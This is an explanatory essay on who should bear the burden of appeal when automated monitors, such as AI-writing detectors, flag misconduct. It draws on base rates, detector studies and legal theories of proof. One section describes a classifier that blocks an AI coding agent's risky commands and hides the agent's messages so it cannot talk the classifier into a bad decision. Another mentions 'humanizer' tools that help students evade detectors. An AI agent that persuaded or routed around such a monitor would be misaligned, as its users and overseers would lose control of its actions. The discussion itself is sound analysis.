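# Who should bear the burden of appeal when automated monitors flag misconduct

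## From an automated flag to a sanction

An automated monitor is a system that examines conduct, or traces of it, and flags some cases as possible misconduct. Universities run monitors on essays, benefits agencies on claims, online platforms on posts and accounts, and software companies on the actions of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. A flag is an allegation against one person or agent, the flagged party. It goes to an institution that can impose a sanction, such as a failed course, a stopped payment, a closed account or a blocked command. Some flags are false positives, meaning that the flagged party did nothing wrong. The burden of appeal is the work, time and sometimes money it takes to get a flag reconsidered, along with the risk that the attempt fails. Whoever writes the institution's rules decides who bears this burden.

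### The steps

A monitor for AI-written text first estimates how much of an essay came from a language model. This score is not the probability that the student cheated, which also depends on how common cheating is among the essays the monitor examines. A threshold then turns the score into a flag. Turnitin's help page *Why is the AI Writing Detection report score showing as \*%?* puts the threshold at 20 percent. For scores from 1 to 19 percent, the teacher sees an asterisk, with no figure or highlighted passages, which the company says is to avoid false positives. Reports for essays scoring 19 and 20 percent can therefore differ in this way even if the essays are nearly identical.

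Someone may then check the flag before anything else happens. In *Role-specific guide to promoting academic integrity, and managing and investigating academic misconduct*, written for Australia's higher-education regulator, Awdry (2026) treats this check as essential. A 20 percent match in text-matching software may consist of references, a cover sheet and stock phrases. A marker's concern does not prove a case, and an AI detector's result should not be the only evidence against a student.

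The remaining steps are the sanction, in which the institution imposes a penalty or blocks an action; the notice to the flagged party; the appeal, which the flagged party may make; and the final decision, in which a decider upholds or reverses the sanction. Institutions do not all take these steps in the same order. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) is the student complaints body for England and Wales. Under its *Disciplinary Procedures*, a university must tell the student in writing, at the beginning, which offence it suspects and why. It should also hand over the available evidence and give the student a reasonable chance to respond before it decides anything. A finding comes next, then a penalty, then a right of appeal. A platform that removes a post and explains why afterwards takes much the same steps, but its user is without the post in the meantime.

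Awdry notes that markers may have to withhold marks while a misconduct process runs. The delay may feel much like a penalty to a student who needs the mark to graduate or start a job, even though nobody has found misconduct yet.

### Five parts of the burden

The burden of appeal can be divided into five parts, each of which can fall on a different party: starting the review, producing evidence, losing when the evidence is balanced, living under the sanction during the review, and paying for the process.

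Who has to start the review matters because it determines what happens to the flagged party if nobody acts. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, leaves this to the user. After making its decision, the platform must give the user access to a free electronic complaints system for at least six months, but the decision stands if the user never complains. A university that follows the OIA's procedure has to open the case itself, because there is no penalty to complain about until it does.

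OIA's *Academic Misconduct* states that the university must prove its allegation and that students need not prove they did nothing wrong, although they may offer notes and drafts as evidence.

When the evidence is evenly balanced, one side still has to lose. The US Department of Labor once had a "true doubt" rule for certain benefits claims, including those of miners with black lung disease. Under that rule, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the claimant won when the evidence was evenly balanced. The Court struck the rule down in that case, so a claimant with the same evidence would now lose.

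Someone must also bear the consequences of a flag during the review. Students can usually continue their studies during an investigation, according to the OIA. But a claimant whose payments stop on the day of a false flag goes without the money until someone corrects the error.

Of the burdens of an appeal, cost is the easiest for rules to shift away from the flagged party. When a user takes a platform to an outside dispute body, Article 21 of the same EU act makes the procedure free or nearly free for the user. The Czech telecoms regulator (CTU) adds in *Out-of-court dispute settlement body* that a user who wins recovers fees and reasonable costs from the platform, while a user who loses does not owe the platform's costs, so the platform can end up paying for a dispute even when it was right.

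Under the EU rules, the user starts the review and lives with the decision in the meantime, and the platform pays most of the cost. Whether this puts the burden of appeal "on the user" depends on which part of the burden is meant. Courts divide the burden further. In some US jurisdictions, according to vLex's evidence textbook *§ 4.05 Key Points*, a defendant who pleads self-defence must first present some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it.

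### Three legal terms and one essay

That self-defence rule relies on a distinction between two burdens. The burden of production is the duty to bring evidence on a point or lose on it. The burden of persuasion determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. The standard of proof is a separate matter of how sure the decider must be before finding misconduct. An invented case shows how the three differ.

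Nadia hands in a history essay and a detector flags it. Her university's rules require the university to present evidence beyond the flag. The misconduct panel may find misconduct only if it thinks misconduct is more likely than not, and if the panel cannot decide, the university loses.

Suppose that nobody brings anything further. The university has a flag and nothing else, so it has failed to meet its burden of production, and the case ends without a word from Nadia. Now change that one rule, so that a flag counts as misconduct unless the student brings evidence against it. With the same silence on both sides, Nadia loses. She may be guilty, or she may have missed the email. (Awdry's guide warns against this kind of inference: a student's absence from a meeting should not count as an assumption of guilt.)

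The altered rule is a presumption, which can leave the burden of persuasion where it was. In US federal civil cases, *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party facing a presumption to produce evidence to rebut it, but the other side keeps any burden of persuasion it had at the start. Under a similar rule, Nadia could produce her dated drafts, and the university would still have to convince the panel.

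Suppose Nadia does bring them, and her tutor responds with three earlier essays in a much plainer style. The panel reads everything and considers innocence and misconduct equally likely. It would clear her under the university's original rules, but if only the burden of persuasion shifted to her, it would find against her on the same evidence.

Finally, suppose the panel questions Nadia about the essay, gets vague answers, and comes to think it about 70 percent likely that she used AI against the rules. That is enough to find against her if the standard is "more likely than not". The stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence" has no official percentage, but if we take it to mean 80 percent, a panel using it would have to clear her.

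A strict standard of proof does not settle who must bring evidence. Even if the panel has to be 80 percent sure, a lack of evidence does not necessarily favour Nadia. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) explains why, using a lawsuit in which both sides have access to perfectly reliable evidence, such as an undisputed videotape, and know what it shows. Both also expect the plaintiff to win if nobody produces the tape. A defendant whom the tape cleared would therefore produce it. If no tape appears, the court can infer that it is damning, whether the required level of certainty is 1 percent or 99.

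A complete edit history of Nadia's essay could serve as the tape. Inferring guilt from her silence would then be sound only if she had such a history, could access it, and knew that silence would lose her the case. An innocent student may stay silent because she wrote the essay offline or never saw the notice.

Policies use these words loosely. Black's Law Dictionary, quoted in New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?*, uses "burden of proof" for both production and persuasion, while Hay and Spier use it for production alone. Parker (2007), in *Economics of Evidence and Proof*, defines the burden of persuasion as the degree of certainty a decider needs, which others call the standard of proof. Merriam-Webster's *Burden of proof* (1996) warns readers about this overlap.

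The confusion has practical consequences. Under the heading "Burden of proof", Awdry gives the standard as the balance of probabilities and adds that more serious outcomes call for stronger evidence. She also writes that a decider may find misconduct when the student cannot answer questions about the work and there is reasonable cause, based in evidence, to think the student did not do it. In effect, the student must then give a convincing account of how the essay was written. To understand a policy, it is better to ignore its labels and ask what happens if the student says nothing and what happens if the panel cannot decide.

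### Four designs

The table sets out four ways of getting from a flag to a sanction. They are simplified types, and real institutions mix them.

| Design | What the institution does | What the flagged party does | If the flagged party does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction unless the flagged party appeals | Acts first, gives notice, and reviews the case if a complaint arrives | Starts the review, gives reasons, and lives under the sanction meanwhile | The sanction stands |
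| Notice and reply before any sanction | Sends the allegation and the evidence, waits for a reply, then decides | Answers the allegation | The institution decides on the evidence it has |
| Human finding required before any sanction | Assigns a person to check the flag, look at other evidence and make a finding | Answers questions, if the reviewer has any | No sanction follows unless the reviewer finds misconduct |
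| Automatic second check with escalation | Runs a more careful check on every flag and passes some cases to a person | Nothing at first | The result of the second check stands |

The EU's platform rules allow the first design. The OIA's procedure uses notice and reply, and Awdry's guide comes closest to requiring a human finding, although it too gives students a chance to respond. A hearing and a human decision are separable, though universities tend to treat them as one requirement. A reviewer could study the file carefully without ever writing to the student, and an institution could invite a reply and then let software assess it.

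The automatic second check is the least familiar of the four. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programming. Before the agent runs a potentially risky command, a classifier, an AI model that sorts commands into "allow" and "block", makes a quick judgement and errs on the side of blocking. If the judgement is "block", the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons it through, without anyone having to request it. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

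### When the flagged party is an AI agent

Claude Code also shows why the five parts are assigned differently when the flagged party is a machine. The agent receives the reason for a block and can try another route, but it has no standing to appeal. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the classifier's input so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. Anthropic therefore treats an agent's explanation as a possible source of error, whereas a student's explanation is evidence that a fair panel ought to hear.

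The user is the one who can contest the block. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can approve a blocked action from a list, so the agent can retry it, and report false positives to the company. They can also clear some blocks in conversation if they name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) is not enough unless the user also names the branch. The classifier treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

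In Anthropic's account, a false positive "costs a single retry", after which the agent usually finds an alternative. The agent has no degree or rent money at stake while it waits, but its user may lose time or get back incomplete work. Many users now work under this arrangement without having chosen it, because Anthropic made it the default on several subscription plans in August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). When the agent runs unattended, there may be nobody available to consult about a blocked action. The action then does not run, the agent continues with the rest of the task, and the user can object only after noticing what happened.

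## What a flag proves about the party flagged

How much a flagged party should have to do in reply depends partly on how likely the flag is to be right. A detector's error rates describe how it performs on essays whose origin is already known, so they do not settle this by themselves. The panel in Nadia's case starts from the flag and wants to know who wrote the essay.

### From error rates to a probability

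Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that flags 80 percent of AI-written essays and 2 percent of human-written ones. Assume for now that submitting an AI-written essay is always misconduct. If AI wrote 10 percent of the essays, the detector flags 800 of the 1,000 AI-written essays and 180 of the 9,000 human-written ones, so 82 percent of its flags are right. If AI wrote only 2 percent, the detector flags 160 of the 200 AI-written essays and 196 of the 9,800 human-written ones, so only 45 percent of its flags are right. The false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases flagged, is 2 percent both times. The difference comes from the base rate, the share of all monitored cases that involve misconduct.

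The same counting works for any numbers. Let b be the base rate, d the share of guilty cases that the monitor flags, and f the false-positive rate. Among N cases there are N × b × d right flags and N × (1 − b) × f wrong ones. Dividing the right flags by all flags cancels N and gives Bayes' rule:

P(misconduct, given a flag) = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Odds, the number of guilty cases for each innocent one, are often quicker to work with. A flag multiplies the odds by d / f, which is 40 for this detector. At a base rate of 10 percent the odds go from 1:9 to 40:9, and at 2 percent they go from 1:49 to 40:49. After a flag, misconduct is more likely than not only if the base rate is above 1 in 41, or about 2.4 percent. Reaching 80 percent, the figure used for "clear and convincing evidence" in Nadia's case, requires a base rate of at least 1 in 11.

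Mount Royal University's *Advisory* cites a calculation by Bassett and colleagues (2026) for a better detector, one that catches 90 percent of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Its flags could be right less than half the time or more than 95 percent of the time, depending on what share of papers are AI-written, which the university cannot measure.

Surveys give a rough idea of the base rate. The education entrepreneur Anh Do, in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, cites one in which the share of UK undergraduates who put AI text directly into their submissions rose from 3 percent in 2024 to 12 percent in 2026. These are shares of students, not essays, and a student who did this once may have written everything else unaided. If the same percentages applied to essays, a flag from the example detector would have been right about 55 percent of the time in 2024 and 85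 percent in 2026. The base rate also depends on which essays are checked. It is probably higher for a teacher who checks only the essays that already look odd than for a university that checks them all.

### Measured error rates

A good way to measure false positives is to run a detector on writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when hardly anyone could have used AI to write. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, did this with news, blogs, novels, reviews and résumés. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used three years of pre-ChatGPT applications to a US master's programme, with five essays from each applicant. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used abstracts of academic papers. The research group Epoch AI tested the detector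 versions available in June 2026 on published bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a smaller check on human texts from a standard test collection.

| Study | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages in six genres | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–2022 | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | Not tested |
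| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by 99 authors | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 mixed texts | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

These rates are low, but finding no false flags in a sample this size does not show that the true rate is zero. A detector that wrongly flags 0.6 percent of human passages would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of 495. The admissions essays are the sample closest to student work, and the other samples are largely published or professional writing.

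Vendors report rates that are similar or lower. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives 0.004 percent for academic essays, or one in 25,000, which is too low for any of these samples to confirm. Turnitin says its rate for whole documents is below 1 percent when its detector reports at least 20 percent AI writing. The company checked this on 800,000 papers from before ChatGPT, according to Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023). ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* reports that Turnitin's rate for single sentences was about 4 percent, so one highlighted sentence is weaker evidence than a high score for the document. None of the five studies in the table tested Turnitin.

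Some other detectors do far worse. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts by non-native English speakers, drawn from an editing company's archive of 135,389 documents. On the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false-positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The false-positive rate also depends on what an institution counts as a flag. Some detectors label text "mixed" if it seems partly human and partly AI. When Isley and colleagues counted Pangram's "mixed" verdicts as flags, its false-positive rate rose to between 1.4 and 2.8 percent of essays, and between 6 and 12 percent of innocent applicants had at least one flag.

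With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the detector in the example would make 160 correct flags and about 10 wrong ones even at a base rate of 2 percent, so 94 percent of its flags would be correct. If every essay were written either entirely by AI or entirely by the student, a flag from one of the better detectors would be strong evidence.

### Essays that are partly AI

Many essays fall between those two possibilities. Karr and colleagues asked an AI model to improve the prose of human-written abstracts. GPTZero then flagged 38 percent of the older abstracts and 49 percent of the recent ones, while Pangram flagged 64 and 80 percent. The prompt allowed real rewriting, not just grammar correction, but lighter editing can have a similar effect. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) reports that after "extremely minor" edits by one AI model, Pangram flagged 43 percent of human texts and GPTZero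 flagged 65 percent.

Such a flag is correct if the university bans all AI assistance, but it is a false positive if the rules allow help with language. Suppose that, in the example with a 2 percent base rate and a 0.1 percent false-positive rate, another 1,000 students had AI polish their own essays, as the rules allowed. Even at 38 percent, the lowest of Karr's rates, the detector would flag 380 of them. It would then make 160 correct flags and about 389 wrong ones, so only 29 percent of its flags would be correct.

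A lower false-positive rate on purely human text would hardly change that result, because nearly all the wrong flags come from permitted help. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) separates four claims that people tend to run together: that a text resembles AI output, that an AI model produced it, that a particular student used that model, and that the use broke a rule. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a detector can help only with the first two.

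Flags become less reliable when students hide their AI use. Karr and colleagues ran AI-written abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors, and Pangram and GPTZero then flagged fewer than 4 percent of them. Jabarian and Imas found Pangram much harder to fool with a different humanizer, so the result depends on the tools. In Bayes' rule, successful evasion lowers d, so a smaller share of flags is correct. The guilty students who are flagged are then mostly those who didn't try to hide their AI use.

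### Errors that share a cause

Nadia's tutor may feel more certain if a second detector also flags the essay, or if the same detector flagged her previous three essays. Whether that added certainty is justified depends on why detectors make mistakes.

The first detector correctly flagged 160 AI-written essays and wrongly flagged 196 human-written ones. If a second detector has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, it flags 128 of the 160 AI-written essays and about 4 of the 196 human-written ones, so 97 percent of the double flags are right. But if both detectors react to the same plain, predictable style, and the second flags 80 percent of whatever the first flagged, it flags 128 AI-written essays and 157 human-written ones. Only 45 percent of the double flags are then right, the same share as for the first detector alone, so the second flag adds no evidence.

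Repeated flags on one student raise the same problem. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, points out that each student has their own false-positive rate, which the university does not know. Suppose 5 percent of honest students write in a way that leads the detector to flag 40 percent of their essays, and it never flags other honest students. The average false-positive rate is still 2 percent. A panel that applied this average to ten essays by one student would put the chance of four or more false flags at about 3 in 100,000. For an honest student in the 5 percent, the chance is about 62 percent.

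The best-known real example is a 2023 experiment, described by Schnell, in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of the essays, and all seven flagged the same 18. If their mistakes had been unrelated, all seven would have flagged about three essays at most. The 18 essays had low perplexity, meaning a language model could easily predict their wording, and several early detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI.

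Later tests do not support a general claim that detectors are biased against non-native writers. Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for applicants who had submitted English test scores. Turnitin reported a gap only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The same paper notes that the evidence of similar errors with autistic writers is anecdotal. In *Different Time, Different Language* (2026), essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the reverse of the English result. Some current detectors, including Pangram, do not use perplexity.

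Style still affects some detectors. Park and colleagues compared manuscripts before and after professional editing, so the author and content stayed the same. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate from 25 to 32 percent but lowered MAGE's from 17 to 8 percent. Detectors that react to the same edits in opposite ways probably do not share all their mistakes, so checking a flag with a second detector can be useful. To judge how useful, we need to know how often the second detector also flags human texts that the first has wrongly flagged. A high overall rate of agreement does not show this, because it includes all the texts that both got right.

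The admissions essays also provide a rough check on whether the same people are wrongly flagged repeatedly. Each applicant wrote five essays, so if the false flags were scattered, the share of applicants with at least one would be about five times the share of essays flagged. If a few applicants received most of the false flags, the two shares would be close. In 2022, GPTZero flagged 0.3 percent of essays and 1.4 percent of applicants, which suggests the mistakes were scattered.

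Garland's mathematics supports the same conclusion for this group. Suppose some students write so much like an AI model that any detector's flag rate on their essays is within 5 percentage points of its rate on AI text. A detector that catches 80 percent of AI text must then flag at least 75 percent of those students' essays. If they made up a tenth of the student body, the average false-positive rate would be at least 7.5 percent. For the average to be 0.1 percent, at most about one student in 750 could write this way. But that student would be flagged repeatedly and would look like the worst offender in the university.

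### The prisoners in the yard

Suppose the panel knows that 82 percent of flags like Nadia's are right. That meets the "more likely than not" standard, but many people would hesitate to find against her on the flag alone. Philosophers and legal scholars have long argued about whether this hesitation makes sense.

In a standard example, 99 of 100 prisoners exercising in a yard attack a guard and one stands aside. A camera records the attack from too far away to identify anybody. A prosecutor charges one of the hundred, chosen at random, with no other evidence. The chance that he is guilty is 99 percent, but most people think a court should not convict him. They would accept testimony from an eyewitness who was right less than 99 percent of the time. Experiments with mock jurors have similarly found that evidence that makes guilt more probable does not always make a guilty verdict more likely.

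One explanation is that a finding needs individualised evidence, which is causally linked to what this particular person did. An eyewitness names the prisoner because she saw him attack. The count of 99 in 100 has no such link to him and would apply just as well to the man who stood aside. Critics reply that a court has to infer the link between the attack and the testimony from how reliable such witnesses usually are, which is another statistic.

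A detector's score partly meets this requirement. The detector analyzes Nadia's own essay, and if an AI model wrote the essay, the model's typical wording caused the flag. But the probability of 82 percent also depends on the base rate, the share of students who cheat, which has no link to her. With the same essay and the same flag, the panel would find against her at a base rate of 10 percent and clear her at 2 percent.

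Another explanation is based on whether evidence is sensitive, meaning that it would probably not have existed had the person been innocent. The yard statistic is not sensitive, because 99 of the 100 men would have attacked the guard whichever one stood aside. An honest eyewitness, however, would probably not have named an innocent man. The main objection is that a court will make more mistakes if it rejects evidence that is right 99 percent of the time but accepts testimony that is right 90 percent of the time. Defenders of sensitivity reply that if the statistic were enough to convict, a prisoner would face the same punishment whether or not he joined the attack, so the law would give him no reason to stand aside.

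Whether a flag on an essay is sensitive depends on the writer. If the detector rarely flags what Nadia writes unaided, it probably would not have flagged an honest essay, so the flag is sensitive. If her ordinary style sets it off, she would have been flagged anyway. A university can test this by running the detector on writing of similar length and type that she produced under supervision. If the detector doesn't flag that work, the original flag becomes more convincing, but if it flags the work repeatedly, the original flag is nearly worthless as evidence.

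On a third view, evidence differs in whether a mistake would need explaining. If an eyewitness is wrong, there must be a reason, such as bad light or a grudge. If a prisoner is chosen at random from a hundred, one of whom is innocent, and turns out to be the innocent one, nothing needs explaining. Detector errors look more like the second case, because a university that accepts a 2 percent false-positive rate expects to flag some honest students. But witnesses have known error rates too, and it is hard to say why their mistakes need an explanation if a detector's do not.

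Together, these accounts give a panel reasons to treat a flag as weaker evidence than its percentage suggests, especially when the probability of misconduct depends heavily on the base rate or when nobody has checked how well the detector works on this student's writing. None of them rules out classifier scores altogether.

### What a flag can justify alone

A flag can justify a closer look even if it is more likely wrong than right. At 45 percent, Nadia's essay is far more suspicious than the average essay, and a closer look does her little harm if nothing else happens meanwhile. But it should produce a different kind of evidence, because a teacher who rereads the essay for signs of AI is judging style again, and human readers can be poor at that. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, raters gave 30 verdicts on purely human texts. They called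 12 "mixed" and got 13 of the other 18 wrong. Asking Nadia why she chose an example, or how her argument applies to a new one, produces evidence that the finished text does not contain.

A temporary measure is worthwhile if the harm it prevents when the flag is right, multiplied by the chance that the flag is right, exceeds the harm it does when the flag is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the flag is wrong. If the flag has a 45 percent chance of being right, the harm prevented must be at least 1.2 times the harm done to an innocent party. At 82 percent, a ratio of less than one quarter is enough. Temporary measures are rarely justified for a flagged essay, because the essay does no further damage while a panel reads it. A payment to a suspected thief or a destructive command from an AI agent may be impossible to undo, which can justify a short block on weak evidence. The block should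 be easy to lift and should end unless someone confirms the suspicion.

To find misconduct based on a flag alone, an institution would have to measure the monitor's false-positive rate on similar people and tasks. The probability of misconduct given the flag would have to meet the standard of proof, even at the lowest plausible base rate. The institution would also need some reason to think that this person would not have been flagged if innocent. Finally, the monitor would have to detect what the rule forbids, which an AI detector cannot do where students are allowed to use AI for some purposes.

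Turnitin itself agrees with Awdry's guide that a detector's result should not stand alone, and the University at Buffalo told ABA Journal that its instructors need additional evidence to reach the "more likely than not" standard. Text-matching software points to the source a student may have copied, so a panel can compare the two passages. Because an AI detector provides no such source, the evidence for a finding has to come from elsewhere, such as drafts, notes or the student's own account of the work.

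## Who should have to prove what

A misconduct panel sees drafts and notes only if someone produces them. Either the university looks for evidence beyond the flag or Nadia brings some, and the burden of production determines who loses if neither does. Hay and Spier offer a rule for assigning this burden based only on the probability of misconduct and the effort each side would need to prove its case.

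### The cheaper proof

Hay and Spier model a lawsuit, but the university can stand in for the plaintiff and Nadia for the defendant. As in their videotape example, both sides can produce conclusive evidence and know what it shows, while the panel does not know. Hay and Spier also assume that producing the evidence is always worth the cost to a party that would otherwise lose.

If the university has the burden, Nadia never gains by producing the evidence. If it shows that she used AI, producing it either loses her the case or repeats what the university has already brought. If it shows that she wrote the essay, she wins without producing it, because the university has nothing to bring. The university expects her to stay silent, so it produces the evidence when there is misconduct to show and otherwise drops the case. If Nadia has the burden, she produces the evidence only if it clears her,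 and the university produces nothing.

Guilty students lose and innocent students win under both arrangements, so the choice affects only the amount of work. A burden on the university creates work when the student is guilty, and a burden on the student creates work when she is innocent. To keep the expected work as low as possible, the accuser should carry the burden when:

probability of misconduct × accuser's cost of showing it < probability of innocence × accused's cost of showing innocence

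At a base rate of 10 percent, the example detector made 800 correct flags and 180 wrong ones. Suppose the university needs two hours to prove a case and a student needs four to disprove one. Proving the 800 correct flags would take the university 1,600 hours, while disproving the 180 wrong ones would take students 720, so the students should carry the burden even though a disproof takes twice as long as a proof. The university should carry it only if a disproof takes more than 800/180, or about 4.4, times as long as a proof. At a base rate of 2 percent, with 160 correct flags and 196 wrong ones, that threshold falls to about 0.8, so the university should carry the burden even if a proof takes slightly longer than a disproof.

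Bayes' rule splits the probability into its parts. With b, d and f as before (the base rate, the share of guilty cases flagged and the false-positive rate), the accuser carries the burden when:

b × d × accuser's cost < (1 − b) × f × accused's cost

In Hay and Spier's illustration, 90 percent of people obey the law and the plaintiff's proof costs 50 percent more than the defendant's. The plaintiff should still carry the burden of proof unless the facts already before the court are at least six times as likely after wrongdoing as after lawful conduct. A surgical instrument left inside a patient easily passes that test, and courts do put the burden on the surgeon. A flag from the example detector also passes, because it is 40 times as likely for an AI-written essay as for a human-written one.

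The more accurate the monitor, the stronger the case for placing the burden on the people it flags. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, an AI-written essay is 800 times as likely to be flagged as a human-written one. Even if only 2 percent of essays were AI-written, a student's proof would have to cost about 16 times as much as the university's before the university should carry the burden. Far fewer innocent students would be flagged, but those who were would still bear the full burden of proof.

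How much work it takes to prove something depends on who holds the evidence. Hay and Spier use this to explain why a debtor has to show that he paid (he should have the receipt) and why American taxpayers carry the burden of proof in tax court. A student similarly holds the edit history of a document. The university could demand that history, but it would then have to read the histories of innocent students as well as guilty ones, and Hay and Spier count such searches as part of the work of proof.

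### When innocence cannot be proved

It is sometimes easy to prove a negative by showing a positive fact that does not fit the accusation. A parent whom a benefits agency suspects of having emigrated, for example, can show that she has been at work in the country all year. Dated drafts can support a student's claim that she did not use AI, but less conclusively, since a student can retype AI text by hand. A student who wrote her essay in one sitting and saved only the final version has no such fact to show.

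In practice, a student who kept no drafts spends very little time on proof and loses, so the formula has to count the wrongful finding itself instead of treating her time on proof as infinite. If, at the 10 percent base rate, 54 of the 180 innocent students kept no drafts and retaking a wrongly failed course takes 150 hours, then putting the burden on students takes 504 hours of proof from the other 126 and 8,100 hours of retaken courses, or 8,604 hours in all. Putting it on the university still takes 1,600 hours. Seven students without drafts would be enough to reverse the original answer.

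That comparison makes a burden on the university look better than it is, because the university cannot see what a student typed into a chatbot at home. If it can prove only 400 of the 800 guilty cases, putting the burden on it takes 800 hours of work and leaves 400 cheats unpunished. The two burdens are then equally bad if one unpunished cheat does as much harm as about 19.5 hours of work, roughly an eighth of the harm of a wrongful fail. Someone who thinks a wrongful fail is ten times as bad as an unpunished cheat should put the burden on the university, but should put it on the students if they think it is only five times as bad. At a base rate of 2 percent, with the same proportions, an unpunished cheat would have to do about three-quarters as much harm as a wrongful fail to justify a burden on the students.

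Silence is also weaker evidence than in the model, where every innocent student who has the burden speaks up. At the 2 percent base rate, if 59 of the 196 innocent students have nothing to show, the silent group has 160 guilty students and 59 innocent ones. Silence then raises the probability of misconduct from 45 percent after the flag to 73 percent, but more than a quarter of the silent students did nothing wrong. That share would be higher if some innocent students missed the notice or some guilty ones forged drafts.

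Hay (1997), in *Allocating the Burden of Proof*, adds mistakes to the theory. He argues that courts nearly always put the burden on the accuser because accusers may be unsure whether they are right, or may hope that the other side will settle a weak case to avoid the trouble of fighting it. If accusers always knew the truth, and knew that the case would go to a hearing, they would have no reason to bring a false accusation. Every case would then be sound, and putting the burden on the accused would create no work, because no accused person would have anything to present.

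A university that acts on flags receives right and wrong ones mixed together and cannot separate them without work, and an innocent student may accept a small penalty to end the matter. Hay finds that a burden is heavier when the party carrying it has more at stake and when a mistake against that party does more harm. This favours the student more when the penalty is expulsion than when it is a request to resubmit.

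### Effects on people nobody has flagged

Hay and Spier argue that, under their assumptions, the burden of proof should not affect whether people obey the law, because the guilty lose and the innocent win whoever bears it. If some innocent people lose, this conclusion no longer follows, and people may change their conduct well before any case reaches a panel.

Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) starts from this effect on conduct and examines how strong the evidence must be before a decision-maker imposes a sanction. It leaves aside who must produce the evidence and who wins a tie. But in practice, who must produce evidence affects how much is needed for a sanction. If a flagged student loses unless she produces something, the flag is sufficient evidence whenever she stays silent, which is a weak requirement.

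Kaplow considers a system of monitoring or auditing in which one group can do something harmful and another can do something harmless that looks similar. Both groups compare what they would gain from acting with the expected sanction, which is the chance of being picked out times the chance of a finding against them times the penalty. A weaker evidence requirement raises the expected sanction for both groups, which deters some harmful acts but also discourages, or "chills", some harmless ones. The best requirement balances these two effects.

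Suppose a university lets students use AI to polish their own prose. GPTZero flagged 38 percent of the older abstracts that Karr and colleagues had an AI model polish. Assume that polished essays are flagged at the same rate, that 30 percent of flagged students have no drafts, and that a student loses 150 hours if the panel finds against her. If the panel finds against every flagged student without drafts, a student who polishes an essay faces an expected loss of 0.38 × 0.3 × 150, or about 17 hours. If polishing is worth only two hours to her, she is better off not doing it, even though the rules allow it. If the panel required stronger evidence and wrongly found against only 1 percent of flagged students who had polished their own prose, her expected loss would be 34 minutes and she could reasonably carry on.

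Suppose a student could save 20 hours by having AI write the whole essay, and the detector flags 80 percent of such essays. The expected penalty would be 120 hours if every flagged cheat lost their case, and 60 if the university could prove only half of the cases. Either is enough to deter this student. If the student uses a humanizer that cuts the chance of a flag to 4 percent, the expected penalties fall to 6 hours and 3, and neither is enough. In both situations, the weaker requirement deters no additional cheats but still chills the honest student. Real students don't know these odds and few would do the calculation, but the example shows that what matters to Kaplow is how many people would decide differently under a different requirement.

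Kaplow would therefore require very strong evidence when mistakes would discourage a lot of useful activity and the misconduct either does little harm or is hard to deter. Weak evidence can be enough when the misconduct is disastrous and easily deterred and there is little innocent activity to discourage. The best requirement, in his view, has almost nothing to do with whether guilt is more likely than not.

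A stricter requirement can increase the number of innocent people found guilty. Suppose 1,000 students polish their essays, 380 are flagged, and the panel wrongly finds against 30 percent of those flagged, or 114 students. The university then tightens its requirement, the 30 percent falls to 20, and another 1,000 students feel safe enough to polish their essays. Now 760 are flagged and 152 are wrongly found guilty. Each student who polishes an essay faces a lower risk, and more students are using help that the university wants them to have. But a university that judged its procedure by the number of wrongful findings would conclude that the reform had failed.

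The weakness of this approach is that it depends on quantities that Kaplow concedes are likely to be hard to establish. A university can count its appeals much more easily than it can count the students who stopped using a permitted tool.

Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, also treats litigation as a way to influence conduct, but asks who must prove what. Sanchirico finds that a dispute about how one party behaved affects incentives most when the other party bears the burden of proof. Much existing law fits this pattern. An accident victim must prove that the driver was negligent, but the driver must usually prove any claim that the victim was careless too. Whether Nadia used AI is a question about her conduct, so the university should have to prove that she did.

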